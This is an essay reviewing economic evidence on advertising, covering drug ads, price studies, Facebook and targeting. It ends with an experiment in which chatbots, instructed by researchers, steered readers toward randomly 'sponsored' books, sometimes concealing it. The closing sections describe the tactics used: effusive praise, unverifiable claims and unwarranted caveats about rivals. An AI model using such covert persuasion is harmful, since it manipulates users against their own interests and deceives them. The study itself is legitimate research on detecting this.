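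Shapiro estimates that 90% of advertising's effect on an antidepressant brand's share disappears within two months, while the effect on total antidepressant use takes six months to fade as much. This may be because much of each commercial describes depression, how the drug works and its side effects, so a viewer may remember the illness and forget the brand. Her doctor also has a say in which drug she gets, and she may try another if she can't tolerate it. *Promoting Wellness* (Shapiro, 2022) later used television borders again and found that a 10% increase in antidepressant advertising led to 0.3% more new prescriptions but had no effect on how often patients switched drugs.

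The 2018 result depended on the border comparison. When Shapiro analysed whole television markets without allowing for lasting differences between places or national changes over time, advertising appeared to be mostly business stealing, with effects that faded by only 3 or 4% a month. One likely reason is that firms advertise most where people already prefer their brands. This is a reason to be cautious about the older studies, although Lambin tested for this kind of bias and thought the risk in his data was limited.

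Antidepressant makers therefore resemble the roasters who would benefit from a joint campaign. Shapiro found that they advertised a little less where their rivals advertised more. He also simulated a cooperative that set advertising for the whole industry. It would advertise four times as much as competing firms, raising antidepressant use by 18% and industry profits by 14%. He regards these figures as upper bounds, because the simulation assumes that competing firms take full advantage of each other's advertising.

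Sinkinson and Starc found more business stealing among statins, the class of drugs that includes Lipitor and Crestor. They relied on the 2008 American elections, when candidates bought so much television time that they displaced drug advertising in New Hampshire, Iowa and South Carolina in January, and in Indiana, Pennsylvania and North Carolina in May. The candidates' reasons for buying the time were unrelated to cholesterol. Lipitor's maker, Pfizer, also withdrew a campaign that Congress and others considered misleading, which left Crestor as the only statin advertised on television from April to August. This helped Sinkinson and Starc separate the effect of a firm's own advertising from the effect of its rival's.

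They estimate that a 10% increase in a statin's advertising raises its revenue by about 0.8%, and that the same increase in rival advertising lowers it by about 0.5%. But unadvertised statins, many of them cheap generics, gained about 0.2% when the brands advertised 10% more. One additional Lipitor commercial in every television market led about 40 more people to start taking Lipitor and about 17 fewer to start taking Crestor. Advertising therefore brought new patients into treatment, and the advertised brands competed for them.

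The difference from antidepressants is probably because statins are close substitutes with few side effects, so a patient has little reason to switch from the first one she gets. The audience also seems to matter. *The effects of physician and consumer advertising on prescription drug demand*, a dissertation on 105 drugs, reports that advertising to doctors reduced competitors' prescriptions, while advertising to consumers had a positive spillover of 15%. Doctors already know the treatments exist, so advertising to them may do little except change which brand they prescribe.

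Advertising can also expand the market for products other than prescription drugs, which are unusual because the buyer needs a doctor's approval and regulators control the content of commercials. Shapiro cites an experiment in India in which online restaurant advertisements helped rival restaurants, and studies that found similar spillovers from online and postal advertising for other products.

### What would happen under a ban

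Sinkinson and Starc used their estimates to simulate a ban on statin advertising throughout 2008. About 636,500 fewer people would have started taking a statin, roughly 2% of all patients. Most of the lost sales would have been of unadvertised drugs. Crestor's sales would hardly have changed, because losing its own advertising would have reduced them about as much as the loss of Lipitor's advertising would have raised them. Lipitor would have sold more in the months when only Crestor actually advertised and less during the rest of the year.

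In an earlier version of the paper, from 2015, Sinkinson and Starc estimated that revenue from the advertised drugs would be 21–24% higher if their rivals' advertising had no effect. But a ban on all statin advertising would reduce the quantity sold by only 2.6% for Lipitor and 1% for Crestor. The payoff table therefore describes the two leading brands fairly well, although they would profit from a ban only if they saved more on advertising than they lost in sales. The table leaves out the patients who would go untreated under a ban and the generic manufacturers who would lose customers.

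The table also assumes that firms don't change their prices when they stop advertising. Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2016), in *The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets*, drop this assumption. They estimated how exposure to advertisements affected people's purchases of crisps and simulated a ban. In the simulation, firms cut prices and some people switched to other junk foods, both of which reduced the health benefits. Lower prices would also offset some of the firms' savings on advertising. If advertising had been limiting price competition, a joint ban might even leave the firms worse off.

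The best-known real ban is on cigarette commercials, which American television and radio stations stopped carrying in January 1971. Textbooks often present it as a prisoner's dilemma that the government solved for the tobacco companies, whose profits are said to have risen when they no longer had to match each other's commercials. But any rise could have had other causes. Regulators had been requiring stations to air anti-smoking messages for free, and most of those messages disappeared along with the commercials, which may have helped keep people smoking.

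The ban on television cigarette advertising may also have weakened competition. Eckard (1991), as summarised by Bagwell, found that the market shares of brands and firms became more stable after the ban, and that the leading brands' shares stopped declining. If profits rose because newer brands could no longer challenge the leaders, the increase came partly from smokers and smaller competitors, not only from an end to wasteful spending. The companies could still compete by advertising in magazines and on billboards, and in 2001 Philip Morris spent $1.32 billion advertising its cigarettes and beer.

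### How large the effects are

The effects of conventional advertising are usually small. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman used the borders between television markets to study 288 consumer brands. For a typical brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.1%. For more than 80% of the brands, a little more advertising would have cost more than it earned.

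Paid search advertising can be just as ineffective. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes experiments in which eBay switched off some of its search advertisements. Advertisements that appeared when people searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit, because without them people clicked on the free link instead. Advertisements on other searches did attract new and infrequent users, but most of the money went on regular customers, whose purchases the advertisements did not affect.

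Often nobody knows whether an advertising campaign worked. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large experiments by American retailers and brokerages. In the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that appeared to break even could easily have lost or earned half its cost.

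The effect of an advertisement on sales is hard to measure because individual spending varies far more than any advertisement is likely to change it. Suppose a retailer's customers spend $7 each on average, with a standard deviation of $70. An advertisement costs 20 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit, so it breaks even if people spend 40 cents more. The retailer shows the advertisement to 100,000 people, compares them with a holdout group of the same size and finds exactly a 40-cent difference. The standard error is 70 × √(2/100,000), or about 31 cents. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 cents in sales per person to a gain of about $1.01, so the advertisement could be useless or very profitable.

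These results support Hayek's view that sellers cannot dictate what people want. They are weaker evidence that advertising does not make preferences a worse measure of welfare, because most of them measure the effect of a small increase in advertising by a firm that already advertises. Returns usually diminish, so a firm's existing advertising may have a larger effect per dollar than additional advertising would. Sinkinson and Starc make this point about their own estimates.

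Border studies also miss some effects of advertising, because they compare places that differ in local advertising. Most antidepressant advertising was national and reached both sides of every border. If decades of national commercials had gradually changed how Americans think about sadness, prescriptions would have risen on both sides, and comparing neighbouring counties would not reveal it. There is some evidence against very long-lasting effects, since most of the effect on a brand's sales disappears within a year in the surveys that Bagwell reviews. But people can keep the habit of buying a kind of product even after the advertised brand loses its advantage.

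A small average effect can also include larger effects on particular people. New patients accounted for most of the effect in the statin study, and new or infrequent users for most of the effect at eBay. These people have little experience of the product, so even without advertising, their choices would give a system weaker evidence of what is good for them. Small percentages can also affect many people, as the 636,500 statin patients show.

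How much a small effect matters also depends on how the data is used. If customers like two espresso machines equally but advertising gives one of them 1% more clicks, a recommender may put that one at the top of the page for everybody. The commercials in these studies were also the same for every viewer, so their effects are weak evidence of how persuasive a chatbot could be in conversation.

### Whether rival persuasion cancels out

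A defender of advertising might accept all this and reply that competing advertisers push people in opposite directions. Each roaster praises its own coffee, and the effects on the buyer cancel out. On this view, the advertising wastes money but does not distort preferences.

At best, this works when competitors have equal budgets and are equally persuasive, which is often not the case. Only three companies advertised antidepressants on television in the period Shapiro studied. Other branded drugs had low market shares or belonged to very small companies that may not have had advertising departments. Even two firms with equally good products may spend different amounts. A firm that earns $8 on each sale can afford to pay four times as much to win a customer as a firm that earns $2, and the extra $6 may come from a higher price.

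In 2008, Pfizer withdrew its advertising campaign for the statin Lipitor. Lipitor's sales fell by 2% that year, while sales of Crestor, a rival statin, rose by almost 29%. Advertising was not the only cause, because Crestor's maker also published a favourable clinical trial that April.

Evenly matched campaigns can still change individuals' preferences. Suppose 5,000 people prefer each of the two coffees, and each campaign persuades 1,000 of the other brand's customers to switch. Both firms still sell 5,000 bags, so an analyst who looks only at total sales will see no change. But 2,000 people now buy the coffee they used to like less. A recommender that learns each customer's tastes separately will treat these purchases as real preferences and keep offering those customers the coffee they switched to.

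Rivals' advertising may also influence buyers in the same direction. Dubois and colleagues allow for the possibility that advertising for crisps changes how much weight people give to healthiness. If every manufacturer's advertisements encourage people to care less about it, the effects add up, even if no brand wins buyers from another.

The argument is weakest when the alternative is something that nobody advertises. Suppose 3,000 people each have $10 to spare, and 1,000 choose coffee A, 1,000 choose coffee B and 1,000 save the money. In a logit model, the kind of choice model that both drug studies build on, the share of people who choose an option is proportional to *e*^*v*, where *v* is how attractive they find it. If advertising adds the same amount *a* to both coffees, the ratio between them is

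*e*^(*v*_A + *a*) / *e*^(*v*_B + *a*) = *e*^(*v*_A − *v*_B),

so *a* cancels. But the ratio of coffee A to saving is *e*^(*v*_A + *a* − *v*_S), where *v*_S is the attractiveness of saving, and here *a* does not cancel. If the campaigns double the odds of choosing each coffee over saving, 1,200 people choose each coffee and only 600 save. The two brands still have equal sales, but the number of savers has fallen by 40%.

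An unadvertised product can benefit from advertising for a similar enough product, as the generic statins did, but things outside the category do not get this benefit. When people buy more of an advertised product, they have to buy less of something else, save less or work more, unless an insurer or someone else pays. The drug studies show that advertising can expand a category, but they did not measure what people gave up, so we cannot use them to estimate how much advertising reduces saving or leisure.

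Galbraith thought that public services suffered most, because advertisers urge people to want more beer and nobody urges them in the same way to want more schools. This is too simple, since governments advertise vaccinations and banks advertise savings accounts. But a bank can pay for its advertisements from what it earns on deposits, while nobody earns anything when a person spends a free afternoon in the park, so nobody has much reason to pay to advertise that.

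## Whether advertising informs consumers and leaves them better off

Sales figures are weak evidence of whether advertising benefits buyers, because a campaign can attract new customers without doing them any good, or help every buyer find a better price without changing total sales. Economists studying the question looked first at prices, because the informative account of advertising predicts lower prices where sellers are allowed to advertise, while the persuasive account predicts higher ones.

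### Prices with and without advertising

In 1963 about three-quarters of American states restricted advertising for eyeglasses. In *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses*, Benham (1972) used a national survey of medical spending to compare what people had paid. The average pair cost $33.04 in six states that banned all eyeglass advertising, and $26.34 in eleven states and the District of Columbia, where there were no restrictions. Glasses therefore cost $6.70, or about 25%, more in the states with a ban. The difference rose to $7.48 when Benham controlled for buyers' income, age, sex and family size.

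The samples were small, with 50 buyers in states with bans and 127 in the others. Benham also compared North Carolina, which had restricted advertising for years, with Texas and the District of Columbia, which allowed almost any advertising. The price in North Carolina was $19.50 higher, more than double the price in the other two. He treated this gap as an upper bound, since North Carolina had other laws that would have raised prices anyway.

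Benham's explanation is that a shop with low prices needs many customers and has to reach them over a wide area. Where advertising was legal, 36% of people had gone to a clinic or commercial firm for their eye examination or glasses, compared with 15% under a complete ban. The advertisements did not have to mention prices to have this effect, and few of those he found in Illinois newspapers mentioned them. In five states that banned only price advertising, people paid $1.32 more than in states with no restrictions, a difference that could easily be chance. Benham warned that this result depended heavily on the buyers from New York.

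States that ban advertising may also restrict competition in other ways, and the cheaper glasses may have been worse. The price gap hardly changed when Benham accounted for the number of optometrists and opticians in each state. To check whether quality explained the gap, he asked nineteen shops in 1971 to price the same lenses and frame. The average was $31.70 in New Mexico, which restricted advertising, and $25.90 in Texas, which did not. He still could not rule out the influence of other regulations, and suggested tracking prices as advertising laws changed. *I Can See Clearly Now* (Kobayashi and Muris, 2016) describes his article as an early and highly influential example of using differences between state laws as natural experiments.

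In May 1996 the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island law that had barred liquor shops from advertising prices, even in their own windows. This was the kind of legal change that Benham had wanted. Milyo and Waldfogel (1999), in *The Effect of Price Advertising on Prices*, had started recording prices eleven months earlier, sometimes memorising about ten at a time because shopkeepers objected to people writing them down. They collected 6,480 prices for 33 products from 115 shops in Rhode Island and in Massachusetts, where price advertising was legal throughout the study.

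Prices in Rhode Island fell by less than 1% relative to those in Massachusetts, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shops charged over 20% less for the products they advertised in the newspaper, but not for other products. The 20% figure comes from only 22 prices, because just nine of the 58 Rhode Island shops in the sample advertised in the newspaper. Shops that did not advertise there kept their prices the same even when a rival advertised the same bottle. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Price Advertising and Prices*, reported that the prices of other products rose after the ban ended, but the published version does not include this result.

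Stigler's theory predicts that advertising will bring shops' prices closer together, and Milyo and Waldfogel found no sign of this either. People could still learn something useful from the advertisements, because even before the ban ended, the shops that later advertised in the newspaper were about 7.7% cheaper than those that never did. The advertisers also seem to have gained customers. Milyo and Waldfogel had no figures for liquor sales, so they used sales of lottery tickets, which nearly all the shops also sold. The nine advertisers' share of those sales rose from 16.4% in 1995 to 18.4% in the middle of 1997.

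If liquor sales shifted between shops as lottery ticket sales did, about 2% of customers moved to shops that were 7.7% cheaper. That would lower the average price paid by only about 0.15%, although people who chose the discounted bottles would have saved more. The effect might have grown with time. The data stop a year after the ban ended, too soon to show whether the expensive shops would close. Benham's larger gap may reflect decades of such adjustment in the eyeglass trade, differences between states unrelated to advertising, or both, and his data cannot separate the two.

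Rauch (2011), in *Advertising expenditure and consumer prices*, looked beyond eyeglasses and liquor to many industries by studying a tax on advertising in Austria. Each region set its own rate until 2000, when a national rate of 5% made advertising more expensive in some regions and cheaper in others. Firms quickly bought more advertising where it had become cheaper and less where it had become more expensive. More advertising lowered prices in food and education but raised them in alcohol, tobacco, transport, and hotels and restaurants. The price-lowering effect was stronger on average. In *Advertising and consumer prices*, Rauch estimates that abolishing the tax would reduce Austrian consumer prices by about 0.25 percentage points.

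Rauch attributes the price rises to persuasion. A price rise alone is weak evidence of that, because a true and useful advertisement can also raise prices, as the report about the contaminant did in the coffee example. But Rauch also had data from marketing studies on how much information each industry's advertisements contained, and he found that advertising lowered prices in the industries with more informative advertisements. This is a correlation across industries that differ in many other ways, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all advertising works in the same way.

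### Choices that change without relevant facts

Prices show the terms on which people buy, but not whether they have good reasons to. A more direct way to test for persuasion is to change a part of an advertisement that has no bearing on the product. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2010), in *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, did this with a South African lender that mailed loan offers to former customers. The lender randomly varied each customer's interest rate and the content of the letter, including whether it had a photograph, how many example loans it listed and whether it suggested a use for the money.

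The interest rate varied too, so Bertrand and colleagues could compare the effect of each feature of the letter with that of a rate cut. A photograph of an attractive woman brought in about as many borrowers as cutting the rate by a quarter, for example from 8% a month to 6%. Listing fewer example loans and leaving out the suggested use each had an effect of similar size.

Nelson's argument that even an empty advertisement can be informative does not apply here. The same lender sent all of these letters and the photograph was assigned at random, so nobody could have learned anything true about the loan from it. An analyst who used the responses to infer how much people wanted to borrow would get a different answer depending on which letter those people had opened.

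The experiment does not show that the extra borrowers were worse off, since some may have needed the money and used it well. The size of each effect is also less certain than the general finding. Bertrand and colleagues tested many features and found it hard to predict which ones would matter. When researchers test many things at once, chance tends to exaggerate the largest results.

*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg and colleagues, 2015) compared shoppers who knew a lot about a product with shoppers who did not. American shops sell branded headache remedies next to cheaper store-brand versions with the same active ingredient. The average shopper chose the national brand 26% of the time, while pharmacists chose it only 9% of the time. For staples such as salt and sugar, the national brands' share of purchases was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar non-chefs.

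If everyone chose as pharmacists do, about two-thirds of the branded headache purchases would disappear. A shopping assistant trained on ordinary purchases would treat them as evidence that these customers like the brand, and would keep buying it for them. Bronnenberg and colleagues extended the comparison to 50 kinds of health product and 241 kinds of food and drink. They concluded that misinformation and mistakes account for a sizeable share of the extra that people pay for branded health products, but a much smaller share for most food and drink.

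The comparison measures the effect of knowledge, and advertising is only one reason other shoppers lack it. Habit and packaging also help sell brands. An anxious parent may also get real comfort from a familiar name on the box, and on the complementary account, that comfort is part of what she paid for.

### Nine years without advertisements on Facebook

None of these studies measured how well off people were. The largest experiment that tried to do so took place on Facebook, which since 2013 has kept advertisements out of the newsfeed, its main stream of posts, for a random 0.5% of its users. Users stay in the same group for as long as they use Facebook. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared this holdout group with users who saw advertisements as usual.

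In March and April 2022, researchers offered 53,083 users in thirteen countries money to deactivate their accounts for a month. Each person saw one amount between $5 and $100 and could accept or decline it. The researchers later made the offer for real to a random few of those who had accepted, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. They paid the 113 people who stayed away for the month.

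Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the share of people who refused each amount to estimate the payment that half would refuse. It was $31.95 for users without advertisements and $31.04 for users with them, a 90-cent gap that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from advertisements reducing the median value of Facebook by about $3.06 a month to increasing it by about $1.25. (The paper labels the subtraction the other way round, but only this reading fits the two medians.) A large loss is therefore unlikely on this measure, but the interval includes a loss of nearly a tenth of Facebook's value to the median user. Even that loss would be smaller than Facebook's monthly revenue per user at the time, which averaged $5.12 in Europe and $16.10 in the United States and Canada.

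Users who saw advertisements did, however, spend 9.4% less time on Facebook, a difference far too large to be chance. The advertisements may have sent people to other websites, or replaced posts that would have held their attention for longer. A system that maximised time on the site would treat advertisements as a clear loss to users, while one that relied on their answers would find no measurable loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the answers are the better guide to welfare, but they acknowledge that some readers may prefer to rely on what people did.

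Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Sahni and Zhang (2024) in which more advertising on a search engine increased its use. Someone who has just searched for "espresso machine" is looking for a seller, unlike someone reading about a friend's wedding.

The payment question can miss much of the harm or benefit of advertising because it measures how much people value Facebook, not how much they gained or lost from their purchases. Suppose an advertisement on Facebook convinces a user that she needs a milk frother, and she buys one and leaves it in a cupboard. She has lost $80, but she probably won't value Facebook any less. If she is still pleased with the frother, she may even value Facebook more. Her answer reflects her preferences after the advertisement influenced them, and the study cannot measure what they were before.

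People in the holdout group still see advertising on television and other websites, and they see what their friends have bought. If Galbraith was right that people copy their neighbours' wants, some of the influence of Facebook's advertisements reaches users who never see them. Removing advertisements for everybody would also change prices and the products on sale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think some of these wider effects would count in favour of advertising. They cite Deisenroth and colleagues (2024), who found that American markets became more concentrated and prices rose when digital advertising became less effective. The experiment cannot show whether such benefits outweigh the influence that spreads from one user to another.

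Four of the seven authors work for Meta, Facebook's owner, and hold a financial interest in it. Another worked there during the research, and the other two have received unrestricted gifts from the company. They registered the survey in advance, but not the nine-year experiment. Among users who saw the invitation, only 3.1% of those without advertisements and 2.4% of those with them completed the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reweighted the answers to represent all users. They found no significant difference between people with and without advertisements in any region, or among either newer or longer-standing users. This makes the result more credible as a measure of how much people value Facebook, a narrower question than whether advertising is good for them.

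### National advertising and life satisfaction

Life-satisfaction surveys ask people how their lives are going as a whole, so in principle their answers can reflect regretted purchases and envy as well as annoyance. In *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, Michel and colleagues (2019) combined such surveys of about a million Europeans with data on advertising spending in 27 countries over three decades. They found that life satisfaction tended to fall after a country's advertising spending rose, and estimated that doubling the spending would lower life satisfaction by about 3%.

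The result is less precise than a sample of a million respondents suggests, because everyone in a country faces the same national spending in a given year, so the comparison is between several hundred combinations of country and year. Firms also advertise most in good times. If spending peaks near the end of a boom, satisfaction may fall afterwards because of the recession. Michel and colleagues adjusted for the business cycle, for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in the same year, but something else that changed within particular countries could still explain the pattern. They describe their results as consistent with harm from advertising, not as proof of it.

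Even if advertising causes people to report lower satisfaction, their survey answers don't show whether they feel worse. Suppose advertising led Galbraith's household, which had eight of the ten things it wanted, to want twenty. Its members might well report lower satisfaction even though their possessions had not changed. They may feel worse, which is a loss on most views of welfare, or they may feel much as they did before but judge their lives by a higher standard.

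The Facebook and European results are compatible. The Facebook experiment measures what happens when a single user stops seeing one company's advertisements while everyone else continues to see them, whereas the European results concern a whole country's advertising. Harm from social comparison would therefore show up mainly in the European data, but those data are also much more vulnerable to errors caused by comparing whole countries.

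### The products in targeted advertisements

The advertising industry argues that targeting helps consumers by showing them things they want. Earlier researchers mostly tested this by counting clicks and purchases, which show that a targeted advertisement works for the seller. *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) instead examines what else the customer could have bought.

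The researchers had 487 people browse websites on their own computers and send in the links from advertisements they saw. The researchers then used ordinary search results to find competing products, and picked other products at random. A few days later, they showed each person all three kinds of product and asked how relevant each one was and whether they would buy it. They also recorded prices and the quality of the sellers.

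People were more willing to buy the products advertised to them than the random ones, but they were also more willing to buy the competing products from the search results. In both cases this was because the products were more relevant to them, although even the advertised products were not very relevant. The advertisements were more likely to come from small and unfamiliar sellers, which supports the idea that advertising tells people about sellers they wouldn't otherwise find. But those sellers also tended to be of lower quality and to charge more for identical products than the sellers in the search results.

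This suggests that a click on a targeted advertisement is poor evidence that the shopper has found a good deal. The study does not show that she would have done better without the advertisement, because the researchers searched for competitors of the product it had shown her. If the advertisement gave her the idea of buying a frother, she might not have looked for a cheaper one without it. The study also cannot show whether she needed a frother, and it leaves out the time that searching takes. In slides discussing the work, Jiang asked how to define consumer welfare and noted that the participants all used Chrome on desktop computers. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues added a second experiment to the 2023 version of their paper.

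Schnadower Mustri and colleagues describe two 2020 studies of ad-blockers, which are programs that hide advertisements. Todri found that people spent less after installing an ad-blocker, particularly on brands that were new to them. This doesn't show whether they were better off, since they may have missed products they would have liked or avoided buying things they didn't need. Frik and colleagues found that blocking advertisements mostly made no difference to how people fared as shoppers, but their study used laboratory computers, where the advertisements were not based on anyone's browsing history.

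*Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026), a review of this research, finds little evidence that the gains from targeting reach anyone beyond the companies that collect and trade the data, and growing evidence that limits on tracking and targeting can benefit consumers. It objects that much of the work used against regulation looks at short-term effects on one group at a time. Acquisti also co-wrote the study of targeted products, so the two papers are not fully independent. The Facebook experiment does not answer the review's criticism, because it compared targeted advertisements with no advertisements, not with untargeted ones.

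### Telling information from persuasion in practice

Few analysts can run a nine-year experiment, but they can compare how experts and novices respond to the same advertisement. Experts already know most of the relevant facts, so an advertisement that supplies those facts should make novices choose more like experts, while one that persuades by other means may make their choices differ more. The gap between pharmacists' choices and other shoppers' does not by itself show whether advertising widened or narrowed it. A better test would be to show some shoppers an advertisement for the branded remedy and measure whether they became more or less likely to buy the store's version.

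Comparing what experts and novices buy only works when both want the same thing from the product. A pharmacist and her customer both want the headache to go away, but a professional barista and a beginner may buy different espresso machines because their needs differ. Experts can also be persuaded. Advertising aimed at doctors takes prescriptions away from competing drugs, and a doctor who switches may have learned about a better treatment or may just have been persuaded by a good salesman.

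Another approach is to test whether advertising still works on people who have used the product. In *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* (2001), Daniel Ackerberg reasoned that facts about a product should matter mainly to people who have never tried it, while prestige should matter to everybody. He followed households' purchases of a new brand of yogurt and found that its advertisements mainly affected people who had not yet bought it. He concluded that the advertisements were mostly informative. The eBay experiments showed a similar pattern.

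However, persuasion can also wear off after the first purchase. Someone who buys a yogurt because of a misleading advertisement, and dislikes it, will ignore the next one. To tell persuasion from information, an analyst also has to know whether first-time buyers were glad they had tried the product. Someone who buys an espresso machine may not buy another for years, so a seller can profit from a false impression even if it lasts only until delivery.

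Buyers can't fairly test some products by using them. In a 1919 passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Alfred Marshall wrote that advertising could not permanently hold customers who can test a product by experience, unless the product is fairly good for its price. But he made an exception for medicines that claim to treat subtle diseases. Many headaches, for example, pass without treatment, so someone who always takes a branded pill repeatedly sees it succeed and never finds out that the cheaper one would have done the same. She stays loyal through years of use, though she has acquired no special taste for the brand. In such cases, an expert's choice is better evidence than the customer's own repeat purchases.

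An analyst can also separate the effect of an advertisement's content from the effect of seeing an advertisement at all. In the loan experiment everyone received a letter, so differences in response had to come from the letter's contents. An experiment in Canada gave people facts without a sales message. Milyo and Waldfogel report that a public board collected grocery prices and publicised them in one market through newspapers and the post. This information alone made the shops compete harder. Average prices fell compared with a market where the board did not do this, and the differences between shops narrowed.

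The effect of exposure to advertising is harder to interpret. The eyeglass advertisements often gave no prices, but people may still have paid less because they learned that a shop existed. An advertisement full of facts may also succeed because of its picture. It is therefore more useful to check whether buyers respond differently when the facts differ. If an advertisement for an espresso machine gives its noise level and buyers use that information, a quiet machine should gain more from the advertisement than a loud one. If the loud machine gains just as much, buyers are responding to something other than the noise level.

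## Persuasion by chatbots and shopping assistants

Unlike a television commercial, a chatbot can ask a shopper what she likes, describe products in terms of her answers and respond to her doubts. It may also be the only adviser she consults, in which case an advertiser who pays the chatbot's owner could reach her through the source she relies on to judge sellers.

Companies already sell advertising in AI assistants. Microsoft was showing advertisements in its Bing chatbot by 2024, as Tang, Sun and colleagues reported in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), and Google has put them in AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would carry them too, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort". OpenAI promised to label the advertisements, place them below ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those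 answers.

An advertiser who buys space on those terms gets something like a sponsored link on a search page. But a company could also sell the advice itself by instructing its chatbot to favour whoever paid. Outsiders would find this hard to detect without seeing the instructions.

### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared the two arrangements. In January and February 2026 they recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and invited each to choose one to keep. The 5,495 books on offer cost $7.40 on average and came from lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. For each person, the software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average as good and as relevant as the others.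 No publisher had paid for sponsorship. If the promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading language models. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched the request, one of them sponsored. For the chat placement group, the sponsored book came first, but the chatbot described all five neutrally. For the persuasion group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. A fourth group got the same persuasion, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

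| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any steering | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search placement** | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| **Chat placement** | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| **Persuasion** | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| **Persuasion with labels** | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
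| **Concealed persuasion** | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Placing sponsored books at the top of the search page had little effect, since the 22.4% of people who chose one is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference either. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a much larger effect. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it led another 34 people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, which is nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen something else.

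The labels may have slightly reduced how often people chose sponsored books. The reduction was 5.7 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so it could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues had planned their sample to detect differences of about 10 points, so the study may have missed a smaller effect. They also recruited the people who saw labels two weeks after the people who did not, which makes this comparison slightly weaker than one within a single group of recruits. Even with both a warning and labels, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as people whose chatbot did not try to persuade them.

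Persuasion was less effective when concealed, but it still beat chat placement by about 14 points. The results did not depend much on the model. With open persuasion and no labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but only about 80 people used each model, so these differences could be due to chance.

The experiment's conditions made persuasion easier than it is for television commercials, where a typical brand gains about 0.1% in sales from 10% more advertising, so the effects look far larger by comparison. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, and participants had to pick one of a set of similar books that cost them nothing. The chatbot could therefore only move people from one title to another (business stealing), not increase the number of books chosen (market expansion). The experiment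 does not show how often a chatbot could persuade people to spend their own money on a book they would otherwise have gone without.

### How the chatbots persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues had three language models identify persuasion tactics in the chatbots' descriptions of each book, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. In the open persuasion group, chatbots praised sponsored books effusively 96 percentage points more often than other books. They were 65 points more likely to link a sponsored book to something the reader had said about their tastes, and 43 points more likely to give it praise that nobody could verify from the catalogue. Outright false claims were rare. The chatbots also wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each of the others.

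Chatbots were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to unsponsored books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to give unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions.

Being less positive about the alternatives seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues estimate that, in otherwise similar conversations, readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated both kinds equally. The corresponding figure is 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Gushing did not predict success, but the chatbots did it so consistently that there was little variation to learn from. The tactics were not assigned at random, so the conversations that drew out more hedging may also have involved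 readers who were easier to persuade.

A warning that a novel is slow can help a reader who hates slow novels. But the software had chosen the sponsored books at random, so the unsponsored ones did not deserve more warnings. The difference in how often the chatbots gave warnings did not reflect which books were better. It changed people's choices without giving them a relevant fact, as the photograph on the South African loan letters did.

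The experiment also removes the protection that Hayek expected from rival sellers. A single chatbot, acting for one publisher, described all the books, so the other publishers could not promote their own.

### Why people fail to notice

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

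Only 22% of the people in the open persuasion group reported any steering. Even this may overstate how many noticed it, because about 11% reported steering in the two placement groups, where there was much less to notice and guesses about the favoured books were not much better than chance. When the chatbot concealed its intentions, 14.6% reported steering, which was statistically indistinguishable from the placement groups. The people who noticed open persuasion could usually say what the chatbot was promoting, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

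The low figure for the labelled group is more puzzling. These people had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and had seen which ones, yet 60% reported no steering. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. A person may know that a book is sponsored and still take the remark that a rival book "isn't for everyone" as honest advice. Some participants may also have thought that labelled promotion did not count as bias, in which case more of them noticed the steering than reported it.

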